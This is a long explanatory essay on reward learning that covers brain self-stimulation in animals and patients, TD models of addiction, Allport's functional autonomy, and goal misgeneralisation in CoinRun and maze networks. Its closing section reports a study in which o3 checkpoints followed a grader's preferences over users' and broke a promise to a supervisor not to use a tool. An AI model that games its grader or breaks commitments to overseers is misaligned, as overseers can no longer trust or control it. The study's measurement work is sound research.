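An electric current excites every kind of cell near the electrode, so Olds couldn't tell which cells made the stimulation rewarding. Researchers can now make only dopamine neurons sensitive to light, and mice readily press a lever to switch on a laser that activates those neurons.

In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice cut back their pressing as soon as the lever stopped turning on the laser, and resumed when the stimulation came back. Mice working for food give up more gradually. In *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, mice touched a metal spout to stimulate cells in that region. When the researchers turned off the laser but kept the sounds that had gone with it, one group's average fell from 460 touches per session to 48.

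The sounds may have had value of their own and lost it during the 48 touches, since each touch was also an extinction trial. With a learning rate of 0.1, that many trials would reduce a stored value to below 1% of its starting level. The TD rule explains the contrast between stimulation and food less well, because it predicts the same proportional loss per unrewarded press for both. Perhaps a mouse notices sooner that the laser is off, since the stimulation normally comes the moment it presses.

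Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and their colleagues tested whether mice would accept punishment to get this kind of stimulation. The mice pressed to activate their dopamine neurons for 40 minutes a day over almost two weeks (Nature News, *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified*, 2018). The researchers then added a brief foot shock to a random third of the presses. About 60% of the mice carried on, and the other 40% greatly reduced their pressing.

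Before the shocks began, the two groups had stimulated themselves about equally often, so the amount of past stimulation doesn't explain the difference. The mice that carried on had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, to the dorsal striatum. Weakening these connections made these mice less willing to risk a shock, and strengthening them in the other mice had the opposite effect. Both changes lasted six days. A later experiment, *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, also sorted mice into resistant and sensitive groups, although this kind of sorting can divide animals that differ only by degree. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, found that only a fraction of mice kept taking cocaine when they risked a shock.

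### Patients who stimulated themselves

The human evidence consists of a few medical cases. From the 1950s Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in patients' brains and let some patients stimulate themselves by pressing buttons. In a 1963 report, one patient said that the button he pressed most made him irritable, but he kept pressing it because it almost brought back a memory. He said another button gave him more pleasure. In 1972 Heath and a colleague described a man who pressed more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him.

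In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She eventually stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged other people to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back.

These cases show that people can stimulate themselves compulsively, but not how often they would. All the patients were ill, and the woman's stimulation may have been relieving her pain. In the 1972 report, Heath was using stimulation to try to change the man's sexual orientation, so he wasn't a neutral observer of how much the man enjoyed it. Nobody compared these patients with similar people whose buttons did nothing.

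### The lever, the place, the sensation or the signal

An animal that presses for stimulation might value the lever itself. To test this, the researchers who studied the substantia nigra reversed the rule. The laser now came on every ten seconds as long as the mouse left the lever alone, and each press delayed the next stimulation by 15 seconds. All the mice quickly pressed less. They apparently valued the lever mostly for the stimulation it brought, unlike the pigeons that kept pecking a lit key when pecking kept them from getting food.

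Places on the way to the stimulation can gain value too. Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze and timed hungry rats on their first run of each day, before any stimulation. The rats averaged over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. Their last pulse had come a day earlier, so they weren't just reacting to its after-effects.

The sensation of being stimulated is harder to separate from the reward signal. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users chose between a button that gave a very low dose of cocaine and one that gave salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users did much the same for a low dose of morphine. A drug can therefore reinforce a choice without the person reporting any sensation, although people may notice faint effects that they don't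 mention.

In the TD rule, the signal r changes the values of the states that come before it, but r isn't a state and has no value itself. An animal can value being stimulated only if its state representation registers the stimulation, for example as a feeling. The mice that stopped pressing as soon as the laser was turned off had evidently registered whether it was on. They could have been pressing to get the feeling of stimulation, or they could have been pressing because the action had a high cached value and then stopped when they felt that conditions had changed.

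### A drug that keeps the error above zero

Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine chemically, whether or not anything good has happened. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that this could produce addiction by interfering with the TD error. After ordinary learning, V(s) cancels the reward and the error falls to zero. Redish added a term, D, for the dopamine that the drug itself produces, and assumed that no amount of learning could cancel it. When the drug arrives,

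TD error = the larger of r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D and D

The error can therefore never fall below D. Suppose food and a drug each give a reward of 1, the drug has a D of 0.25, the learning rate is 0.5, and nothing of value follows either one. The value of the state that leads to each then changes as follows.

| Trial | Error with food | Value with food | Error with drug | Value with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
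| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 13.2 |

On the fourth trial, the first expression for the drug gives only 0.16, but the error can't fall below D, so it is 0.25. From then on, every dose adds 0.125 to the value, which grows without limit because of this rule. If the drug's extra dopamine only added D to the reward, without the rule, the value would stop at 1.25.

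At first, a learner with these values would prefer an alternative worth 5 to the drug. After 35 doses it would prefer the drug, even though the drug's actual reward had not changed. In this model the drug user makes a mistake, whereas in the economic theory of *rational addiction* the user maximises benefit over time, with later benefits discounted. Redish's model also explains why paying people to abstain can work and why it should work best early, before the drug's value has grown.

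Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow forever, because the body adapts to a drug. He tried a version of his model in which each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. The values then stayed finite, but the simulated behaviour was similar to that of the original model.

Redish cites a study in which rats' dopamine rose both at a cue for cocaine and at the cocaine itself, even after training. This agrees with the model but is a weak test of it, because cocaine raises dopamine by its chemical action, so the second rise would occur even if it had no effect on learning. The quick end to laser self-stimulation fits the model poorly. If stimulating dopamine neurons directly works like D, weeks of pressing should have built up a large value, which would take more trials to wear off than a small one.

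Redish proposed a better test using blocking. If cocaine always produces an error of at least D, an animal should learn about a new stimulus even when another already predicts the cocaine. Redish therefore predicted that cocaine wouldn't show blocking.

Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler ran this test in rats and published the result in 2007. They found blocking with cocaine, as the rats learned less about a new stimulus when it appeared together with one that already predicted the drug. The brain can evidently learn to expect cocaine's effect, at least to a large extent, as it learns to expect food.

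The result is a serious problem for a large D but could be consistent with a small one. In Redish's simulations, the drug had a reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. Suppose the predictions from two stimuli add together, the value of each stimulus changes by half the error on each trial, and the rat has ten trials with both. The new stimulus would reach about 0.13 if the old one already predicted the cocaine, and about 0.63 if neither did. An experimenter would see that difference as blocking. The effects of a small D would add up over hundreds of doses, but so would many other effects of a drug, and a blocking experiment lasting a few sessions can't distinguish them. For now, it is simpler to treat cocaine as a strong reward that the TD rule can learn to predict.

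Addiction also involves more than repeating an action with a high value. Redish notes that addicts are very flexible in how they find drugs. A cached value for one route to a dealer wouldn't help someone whose dealer had moved, so addicts must also use some form of planning. Not everyone who tries a drug becomes addicted, and Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin do.

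### Rats drawn to a rod that shocks them

In self-stimulation, an animal may accept pain to get a rewarding signal. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, instead made rats pursue a source of pain by stimulating a part of the brain that most of them wouldn't work to stimulate.

A metal rod stuck out from the wall of a box and shocked any rat that touched it. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated neurons in its central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward. Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many pushed bedding towards it, as rats do with a threat.

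The stimulated rats kept returning to the rod, taking an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They sniffed it closely, and about two thirds nibbled or chewed it. They flinched at each shock as much as the control rats did, which suggests that it still hurt. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, all five of the stimulated rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod.

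The rats also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod. They poked over three times as often for it as for a sound from their home cage. The groups had only eight and six rats, and the statistical support was modest (p = 0.04 for the main comparison). The sound had also accompanied the laser, so its value may not have come from the shocks.

Two results count against the explanation that the laser simply acted as a reward large enough to outweigh the pain. If the laser gave a reward of 2 and the shock a reward of −1, a TD learner would value approaching the shock rod at 1 and a harmless dummy rod at 2. The rats should then have liked the dummy rod too, but they didn't. Most rats also didn't work for the laser alone. Of 29 rats, including some from a related experiment with sucrose and cocaine, only 7 met the researchers' standard for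 self-stimulation.

That last finding may not hold generally. *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* reports that rats licked an empty bottle to earn stimulation of the central amygdala, and describes the earlier evidence as mixed. Even if the laser itself was rewarding, that wouldn't explain why Warlow's rats ignored the dummy rod.

Warlow and colleagues suggest that the stimulation strengthens a rat's motivational response to things that already matter to it, and that the situation determines whether that response is attraction or fear. When a tone came before a foot shock that the rats couldn't avoid, the same kind of stimulation made them freeze more at the tone. The rod shocked rats only if they touched it, which may be why the stimulation made them attracted to it. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it can't yet be used to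 predict whether stimulation would increase attraction or fear in a new situation.

The attraction depended on continued stimulation. On a day without the laser, the rats approached the rod at first, perhaps because of a stored value, but after one shock they almost entirely stopped chewing it, and some began to push bedding at it.

The experiment shows that an animal can be strongly attracted to something that brings it no benefit and whose effects it still dislikes. Warlow and colleagues interpret this as incentive salience without pleasure. They add that the rats didn't seem to want the shocks. A rat would sometimes hold its paw back from the rod for a moment, as if to avoid a shock, before coming too close. The rats were attracted to the rod, not to the pain. Most of them weren't attracted to the stimulation that made the rod attractive, either.

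### Before the first press

A TD learner has no basis for preferring a lever it has never pressed, however strong the stimulation would be, because the rule updates an action's value only after the learner takes that action.

Suppose the lever's value starts at 0 and the learner already has another action worth 0.2. If the learner always takes the action with the higher value, it will never press the lever. If it picks at random from ten actions, including the lever, on one choice in twenty, it will press about once in 200 choices. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first press raises the lever's value to 0.5, making it the learner's highest-valued action.

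The experiments made this first accidental press likely. Olds put the pedal where a rat would step on it when looking out of the box's only opening, and rats stepped on it about 25 times in their first hour even with no current. With an electrode in one of the best places, a rat began to search the box eagerly after its first pulse and was pressing steadily within a minute or two. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, inexperienced mice pressed little in the first two sessions, when a press gave only a brief light. They pressed more and more over the next five sessions, when a press also stimulated their dopamine neurons.

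So a learner that reaches its reward signal will often come back for more, sometimes despite pain. This doesn't tell us what the learner wanted beforehand. The mice couldn't have known what the lever would do, so their early indifference isn't evidence that they would have turned the stimulation down. The stimulation then taught them to press, so their later pressing isn't evidence that they had wanted a reward signal all along.

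A planner that scored its plans by its reward signal could head for the lever that delivers brain stimulation without having pressed it before, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent heads for the delusion box. One that scored them by food or safety could leave the lever alone. An experimenter could tell the two apart only by informing an animal about the stimulation without giving it any, and nobody has found a way to do that with a rat. People can learn what heroin does without taking it, so their reluctance to try it is more relevant to this question than rats' lever pressing.

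## Human motives that outlast their original reward

Mice that press a lever for laser stimulation of their dopamine neurons cut back as soon as the laser stops working. Some human motives seem to last much longer without their original reward. A miser keeps saving money he will never spend, and a retired sailor may long for the sea when he no longer needs it to earn a living. Philosophers and psychologists wrote about such motives well before the TD rule existed, and they disagreed about why the motives persist.

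In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill claimed that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. One objection is that people also desire money and virtue for their own sake. Mill replied that money starts out no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want it only for the things it buys. Through association with those things, they come to want money itself, and the wish to own it can keep growing while the wish to spend it fades. Money has then become part of their happiness, and Mill thought virtue could become part of it in the same way.

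Mill presumably means that owning coins has become a pleasure, since coins can't literally be part of a feeling. If so, the miser acts for a new reward, and the question is why owning money still pleases him when he has no use for it.

Mill also recognised motives that no longer involve pleasure. He held that desire first produces the will to do something, but habit can later take over. People may then keep doing things they no longer desire, or desire them only because they are used to pursuing them.

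### Skills that supply their own motive

Woodworth (1918), in *Dynamic Psychology*, distinguished mechanisms, which are ways of doing things, from drives, which set mechanisms going. He argued that a mechanism can become a drive. For example, a man may go into business purely for the money and then become interested in the business itself as he masters its problems. He thought such interests were specific, so that a chess player wants to play chess and isn't just using it to satisfy a general curiosity.

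Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, extended this idea to adult personality as a whole. He accepted that every adult motive grew out of an earlier one, but denied that its strength still depends on the earlier one. He compared the adult motive to a grown tree, which came from a seed but no longer depends on it for nourishment. The table gives some of his examples.

| Person | What the motive may first have served | What remains |
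|---|---|---|
| Ex-sailor, now a wealthy banker | Earning a living | A craving for the sea |
| Musician | Answering an insult to his playing | Love of his instrument |
| Miser | Getting through hard times | Hoarding money he doesn't need |
| Craftsman | Praise and a secure job | Refusal to do careless work, even when it would pay better |
| Reluctant mother | Fear of the neighbours and the law, hope of support in old age | Devotion to a child who brings her only trouble |

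These are familiar types and not case histories, so nobody can check what the sailor or the mother found rewarding over the years.

Allport also cited experiments with rats. Rats that had learned a task while hungry often still performed it when full. Rats that had learned a long, difficult path kept using it for a time, even after learning a short, easy one. In another experiment, Willard Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and again four days later. The rats began cleaning their ears more than untreated rats did. A month after the experiment began, their ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them a great deal.

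The first two results are weak evidence for Allport's view. The long path still led to the goal, so taking it was still rewarded. A full rat that keeps working shows only that its current appetite doesn't control the action, as in the devaluation experiments. The ear-cleaning is a closer match because the original irritation had gone. But a month is short compared with a sailor's retirement, and Allport acknowledged that the experiment didn't show whether the habit was permanent.

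William McDougall, who traced human motives to a small number of inborn instincts, raised a different objection. If practice turned skills into drives, the most practised skills would be the strongest drives, but people don't usually walk or get dressed because they have become good at it. His *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?* describes motor habits as "mere inert machinery" that instincts have to set in motion. He made an exception for sentiments, such as love of a particular person, because he thought they had instincts built into them. On his view, the reluctant mother's devotion would come from a parental instinct, and her fear of the neighbours would only have kept her near the child long enough for that instinct to take hold.

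Allport replied that a skill motivates its own practice only while a person is still learning it. A child who is learning to walk will walk for the sake of it, and a new driver wants to master driving. Once the skill is automatic, people use it only to get something else. Interest in art, science or a craft can last a lifetime because nobody ever finishes learning it. Allport presented this as a correction to Woodworth, but Woodworth had already said that a mechanism acts as a drive only when it works fairly well and hasn't yet become automatic.

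The reply fits musicians and craftsmen, who can always improve. It is less convincing for misers, who aren't obviously getting better at anything. It is also hard to test, because one can describe almost any lasting interest as unfinished. Allport conceded in a footnote that some people seem to enjoy walking or talking for its own sake.

### Years without reward and encounters without reward

Allport's examples appear to conflict with TD learning, in which transferred value fades once the reward stops, as in the example of the light, the tone and the food. If money gained its value this way, a miser who never spent any should gradually stop caring about it. Allport claimed such motives persist and may even grow stronger.

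The conflict is sharper for the miser than for the sailor. A simple TD learner lowers a cue's value only when it meets the cue and the reward doesn't follow, so the drop depends on the number of such encounters rather than the number of years. The miser has many of them because he handles his money all the time. The sailor left the sea while he was still earning wages there, and as a banker in the city he has had few chances to learn that it no longer provides them. The rule would leave the sea's value unchanged however long he stayed ashore. It predicts that his longing would fade if he went back to sea and got nothing out of it, but it doesn't explain why the longing should grow while he is away, as Allport said it could.

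Fears raise the same issue. Allport noted that a dog stops salivating to a bell that no longer brings food, whereas one accident can leave a person with a lifelong phobia. But the dog keeps hearing the bell without getting food, while a person who fears driving can avoid cars. Allport also repeated the advice that drivers should drive again immediately after an accident, reasoning that fear becomes fixed with time. Driving again would also provide the extinction trials that avoidance prevents.

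Even someone who does meet the cue again may lose interest slowly. Zimmerman's rats, which had received water after only about one buzzer in ten, kept working for the buzzer long after the water had stopped. Many human activities are rewarded just as irregularly. Extinction can also depend on the setting, so an animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one place may respond to it again in another. A sailor who lost interest in the harbour near his office might still be drawn to the open sea. These effects could explain why a motive that someone seldom acts on lasts a few more years. They don't explain the miser well, because he has encountered his money thousands of times in the same house without reward.

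### Rewards that Allport may have missed

Allport suggested only one or two original rewards for each person. A sailor's life offers friends, excitement and the sea itself as well as wages. The musician presumably likes the sound of his instrument. The miser could still spend his money at any time, so it may continue to make him feel safe. His money is like the chimpanzees' tokens, which remained exchangeable throughout.

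The mother is a harder case, because Allport supposed that her child disgraced her and used up her money and strength. But he also said that caring for the child had become a joy before this trouble began. Her devotion may have come from that joy rather than from her earlier fear of the neighbours, and some of the joy may have lasted through the trouble.

Unnoticed reward could therefore help explain all five people's motives. But someone can always suggest another reward after the fact, which weakens the explanation. To test it, a researcher would have to name the reward in advance, remove it and see whether the motive faded.

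Behaviourists of the time also proposed unnoticed cues as an explanation. An angler who has always fished in fine weather may feel like fishing whenever the weather is fine, even at home in the city. Allport objected that this leaves people's interests to chance. It also doesn't explain why someone with a strong interest seeks out opportunities and overcomes obstacles. A hidden cue might explain when an old desire returns, but not why the cue has kept its power.

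Allport's later definition of functional autonomy allows for new rewards. The definition, which dates from 1961 and is quoted by Tarabay and Teunisse (2020), requires only that the tensions behind an acquired motive differ in kind from those behind the motive it grew out of. A sailor who first went to sea for wages and now loves the wind and waves would meet this definition. His motive would have outlasted its first reward, but it would no longer conflict with TD learning.

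### Objects that keep their pull for months

Some parts of the brain may also hold on to learned values for longer than others. Okihide Hikosaka and his colleagues, who study monkeys, have argued that the head of the caudate nucleus, a region of the striatum, tracks object values that change often, while the tail holds stable values that build up over long experience and can last for months.

Brian Anderson and Steven Yantis reported a similar effect in people. Colours that had earned people money in an earlier task still drew their attention months later, when the colours earned nothing and were irrelevant to the new task.

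The TD rule explains part of this persistence, since a cue can't lose its value while it isn't being presented. But people see the same colours every day without being paid. Either the learned value applied only to the colours in that kind of task, or it survived many unrewarded encounters.

Something can also draw attention without being wanted, as when a colour distracts someone who would do nothing to see it again. Lasting object values could explain why the ex-sailor's eye goes straight to a ship in a painting. They may also help to explain another of Allport's observations, that people with strong artistic interests notice and remember more items about art when they scan a newspaper. But without further evidence, they don't explain why the sailor would give up a comfortable evening to look at the harbour, or why he misses the sea when nothing around him reminds him of it.

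### Continuing out of habit

If habits come from repetition alone, a person may continue an activity that no longer has any value to them. This could explain the rats that stuck to the long path, and perhaps those that went on cleaning their ears. Allport also cited industrial research in which workers sped up for special incentives and kept the same pace after the incentives ended. Allport's businessman, who is already rich but works himself into ill health, might be another example.

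Habit doesn't explain why people long for something they can't currently do. A musician who has to spend a month without his instrument isn't repeating anything, and the situations that normally prompt him to play are missing. If he misses playing, he must want it in some way. The same is true of the ex-sailor. Habit may be enough to explain why the miser puts coins in a box every evening, if he does it without much thought, but it wouldn't explain his distress if someone stole the box.

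### Reaching a goal as a reward

Finishing a crossword brings no food or money, but people enjoy it. Perhaps reaching a goal produces a reward signal of its own, whatever the goal happens to be. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, describe this with a simple formula:

total reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × outside reward

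The goal signal is 1 if the person chose the best available option and 0 if they didn't. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much reaching the goal matters compared with the outside reward, such as points.

An experiment tested the formula against a rival called *range adaptation*, in which people judge a reward by where it falls between the worst and best outcomes in its context. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols, each with a low symbol that gave about 14 points, a middle one that gave about 50 and a high one that gave about 86. People saw each full set 20 times, and also saw pairs of symbols from the same set. The middle symbol appeared in 20 pairs with the low symbol in the first set, where it was the better choice, and in 20 pairs with the high symbol in the second set, where it was the worse choice. People always saw what every available symbol would have given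 them.

Under range adaptation, both middle symbols are worth (50 − 14) ÷ (86 − 14) = 0.5, so people should like them equally. The goal formula favours the first. If 50 points count as 0.5 and ω is 0.46, the average that the researchers estimated, the two symbols give these rewards when they appear in pairs:

first set: 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73

second set: 0.46 × 0 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27

When the two middle symbols later appeared together, people chose the one from the first set 76% of the time and rated it higher, at about 56 out of 100 compared with 39. Molinaro and Collins had registered these predictions in advance, and they found the same pattern in another 55 people. Range adaptation would also predict this preference if people treated each pair as a separate context. To discourage that, the researchers ran a third version in which the unavailable symbol and its points stayed on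 the screen, and the preference remained.

Data from earlier experiments were less clear. In one data set, 800 people chose between a symbol that had given 10 points a quarter of the time and one that had given 1 point three quarters of the time. The first was worth 2.5 points on average and the second 0.75, but people chose the first only 42% of the time. During learning, the first had been worse than the alternative shown with it, while the second had been better than its alternative. The goal formula fitted these data best overall, but range adaptation did slightly better in another data set from 60 people.

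The experiment shows that an option gains value from having been the best one available. Calling this a goal signal is an interpretation, because people might instead learn how each outcome ranks among the alternatives. Molinaro and Collins mention a model of that kind but leave the comparison to future work. They cite a 2022 study by Samuel McDougle and colleagues, in which even an abstract goal that people had memorised only once took on value and contributed to brain signals involved in learning. Reaching a goal activated brain areas similar to those activated by money or points. This is closer to the evidence needed to explain Allport's examples, because a newly memorised abstract goal has no history of reward.

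Suppose an activity brings an outside reward of 1 and also meets a goal. With ω at 0.46, the total reward is 1. If the outside reward stops but the person still counts the goal as reached, the total falls to 0.46. Under the TD rule, the activity's value then settles at 0.46 instead of falling to zero. This example goes beyond the experiment, in which the points never stopped and the whole task was to choose the best symbol, but it shows how a motive could outlast its first reward without any change to the learning rule.

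A goal that always rewarded success equally would have an odd consequence, since a person could simply repeat the easiest one forever. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that people choose goals by the positive surprise they expect on the way. The attraction of a goal is then

attraction = V − (1 − α) × V̂

where V is the goal's true value, V̂ is the person's present estimate of it, and α, which here is not a learning rate, sets how much the value still counts after the surprise has gone. If V is 1 and α is 0.2, the attraction is 1 when the estimate is 0, but only 0.2 once the estimate is correct.

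This resembles Allport's reply to McDougall. A new driver's progress keeps exceeding expectations, while an experienced driver's doesn't. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred tasks at which they were improving. In another experiment he describes, most young children asked to fetch a pencil from a wall took one they could easily reach. When invited to play, they tended to go for pencils they had to jump for. Gershman says the theory isn't yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

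If reaching a goal is itself rewarding, that could explain why the musician, the craftsman and the businessman persist, since they can always set themselves a harder piece, a finer joint or a bigger deal. The miser could keep raising the sum he wants to reach. This explanation fits the ex-sailor less well, because he misses the sea rather than an unfinished voyage. The mother doesn't seem to be pursuing a target either. Gershman treats having a baby as a radical change in what a person finds rewarding, which describes her better than a transfer of value from the neighbours' approval to the child.

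Past reward may also influence which goals people adopt, since Cushman and Morris found that people returned to goals that had come before a win. A person might take up a goal because it once led to a reward, and keep pursuing it because reaching it is satisfying. An experimenter could test this by paying people to reach a goal, stopping the payments, and then letting only half of them see whether they had succeeded. If reaching the goal is itself a reward, those who can see their successes should carry on for longer.

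## Trained networks that pursue what accompanied reward

Researchers can control a neural network's history, unlike that of Allport's ex-sailor. They can decide everything that comes before reward, then separate the reward from what accompanied it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, which was 10. During training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places in each level. The agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin on the way. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent kept its skills in the new situation but used them to pursue something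 other than what had earned it reward.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

### What the learned value responded to

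The CoinRun agent was an actor-critic learner, like the pole-balancing program of 1983, so the researchers could examine its critic's learned values directly. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference.

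The TD rule allows this because the coin and the wall always appeared together just before the reward. Suppose a critic adds a value for the coin to a value for the wall, as the Rescorla–Wagner model adds the predictions from several stimuli. With no discounting, any two values that total 10 would produce no error in training, even if the wall had all 10 and the coin had none. If both values started at 0 and always changed by the same amount, they would settle at 5 each.

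Which feature gets the value therefore depends on what the network learns easily, not on the rule. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about the colour than the shape.

Moving the coin in a few levels is enough to separate the features. If the coin and the wall are worth 5 each and the agent reaches a coin in the middle of a level, it expects 5 and gets 10. Only the coin is present, so only the coin's value rises. Over many levels, the coin's value rises to 10 and the wall's falls to 0. In the experiments, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also learned to get coins placed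 anywhere else.

The agent didn't simply follow its critic's values, either. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent pursuing high-value situations should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. An actor learns from the critic during training but chooses its moves without it afterwards, and this one had apparently learned just to move right.

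A game with keys and chests more closely resembles Wolfe's experiments with chimpanzees and tokens. The agent got a reward only for opening a chest, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

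The TD rule could explain this. Picking up a key had always brought a reward closer, so the critic would have learned to assign value to having one more key. But the researchers didn't report the critic's estimates for this game, and the actor might have learned to collect keys without the critic assigning value to the useless ones.

These tests don't show how long transferred value lasts, because the agents were no longer learning. Wolfe's chimpanzees learned to ignore worthless slugs, but a network with fixed weights can't learn this way, so its persistence isn't evidence of functional autonomy.

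### Inside a maze-solving network

Langosco's group also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the network later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a network trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 region in that corner.

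The researchers tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. The researchers could predict 82.4% of its choices from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. Even after the researchers allowed for the length of the path, the network was more likely to reach cheese that was closer to the fork in a straight line.

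About halfway through, the network has turned the image of the maze into 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high numbers mark the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used them, the researchers replaced the numbers in the 11 grids with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore affected the network's choices mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

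The researchers then raised a single number in one grid, out of 32,768 at that stage. The network often ignored the real cheese and headed for the place that the number represented. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. In small mazes without cheese, the typical probability per step of taking the direct path to the target was 0.65 with one grid edited and 0.70 with all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

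This is unusually direct evidence of what a learner's behaviour depends on. The network's input was a picture of the maze. The reward signal changed the network's weights during training but was never part of that picture, so the network had no direct way to detect the signal and head for it. It headed for the corner or for wherever the cheese seemed to be. But editing the grids is like misleading an animal about where its food is. It doesn't show whether the network would accept fake cheese if it could tell that the cheese was fake, which is the choice the delusion box presents.

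### Learning without a critic

Developers often train language models by a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the network directly to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Many versions have no critic. In one common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a grader, usually an automatic one, scores each answer. The training rule then compares each score with the average:

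change in weights = α × (R − average R) × the direction that makes this answer more likely

Here R is the score of the answer and α is the learning rate. Suppose a model writes four answers to a programming problem, and two pass the tests and score 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.5, so the rule makes everything in the passing answers more likely, with a weight of 0.5, and everything in the failing ones less likely, with a weight of −0.5. If a passing answer contains a pointless step, that step becomes more likely too. Over many problems, pointless steps turn up about equally often in passing and failing answers, so their effects roughly cancel. The model becomes more likely to produce whatever regularly accompanies a high score, including any reasoning that helped to achieve it.

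The two kinds of learner would behave differently in the new-response test with a tone that used to come before food. If the tone has a value of 1 and γ is 0.9, an actor-critic learner that presses for the first time gets a TD error of 0.9, which strengthens pressing even though no food arrives. A learner that uses the rule above scores 0 whether it presses or not, so every score equals the average and nothing changes. It can learn actions that lead to reward, but what it learns about the tone can't reinforce a new action.

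For language models trained without a critic, value transfer by TD learning is therefore at most an analogy. Some language models are trained with a critic, and the TD account can apply to their training, but the CoinRun results show that the resulting behaviour need not follow the critic's values.

Some alignment researchers argue that reward is not the optimization target of such training, meaning that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. The training rule alone doesn't determine whether a network will pursue reward. Suppose a network receives its own past rewards as an input and trains on a game in which the better of two options sometimes switches. It can learn to change options after a few failures, and will keep doing so even with its weights fixed. The rule has then produced a network that tracks reward, although the rule doesn't require this. Language models are also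 trained on ordinary text about graders and training, so they can represent the grader in a way that the maze network couldn't.

### The task or the grader

A model that does what its users want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made these two aims conflict. They define *reward-seeking* as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

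Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. A second set swapped the preferences. None of the documents described a model acting on these preferences. If a copy wrote the same code after either set, the grader's preference wasn't guiding it. If its code changed to match the grader each time, it was following the grader's preference over the users'.

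The first attempt used documents about only one party, which didn't work because models tended to assume that the other parties wanted the same thing.

Like devaluation experiments, this method changes what the learner knows without rewarding either action, so an old habit can't explain the change in its behaviour.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular editing tool, and could then finish a programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

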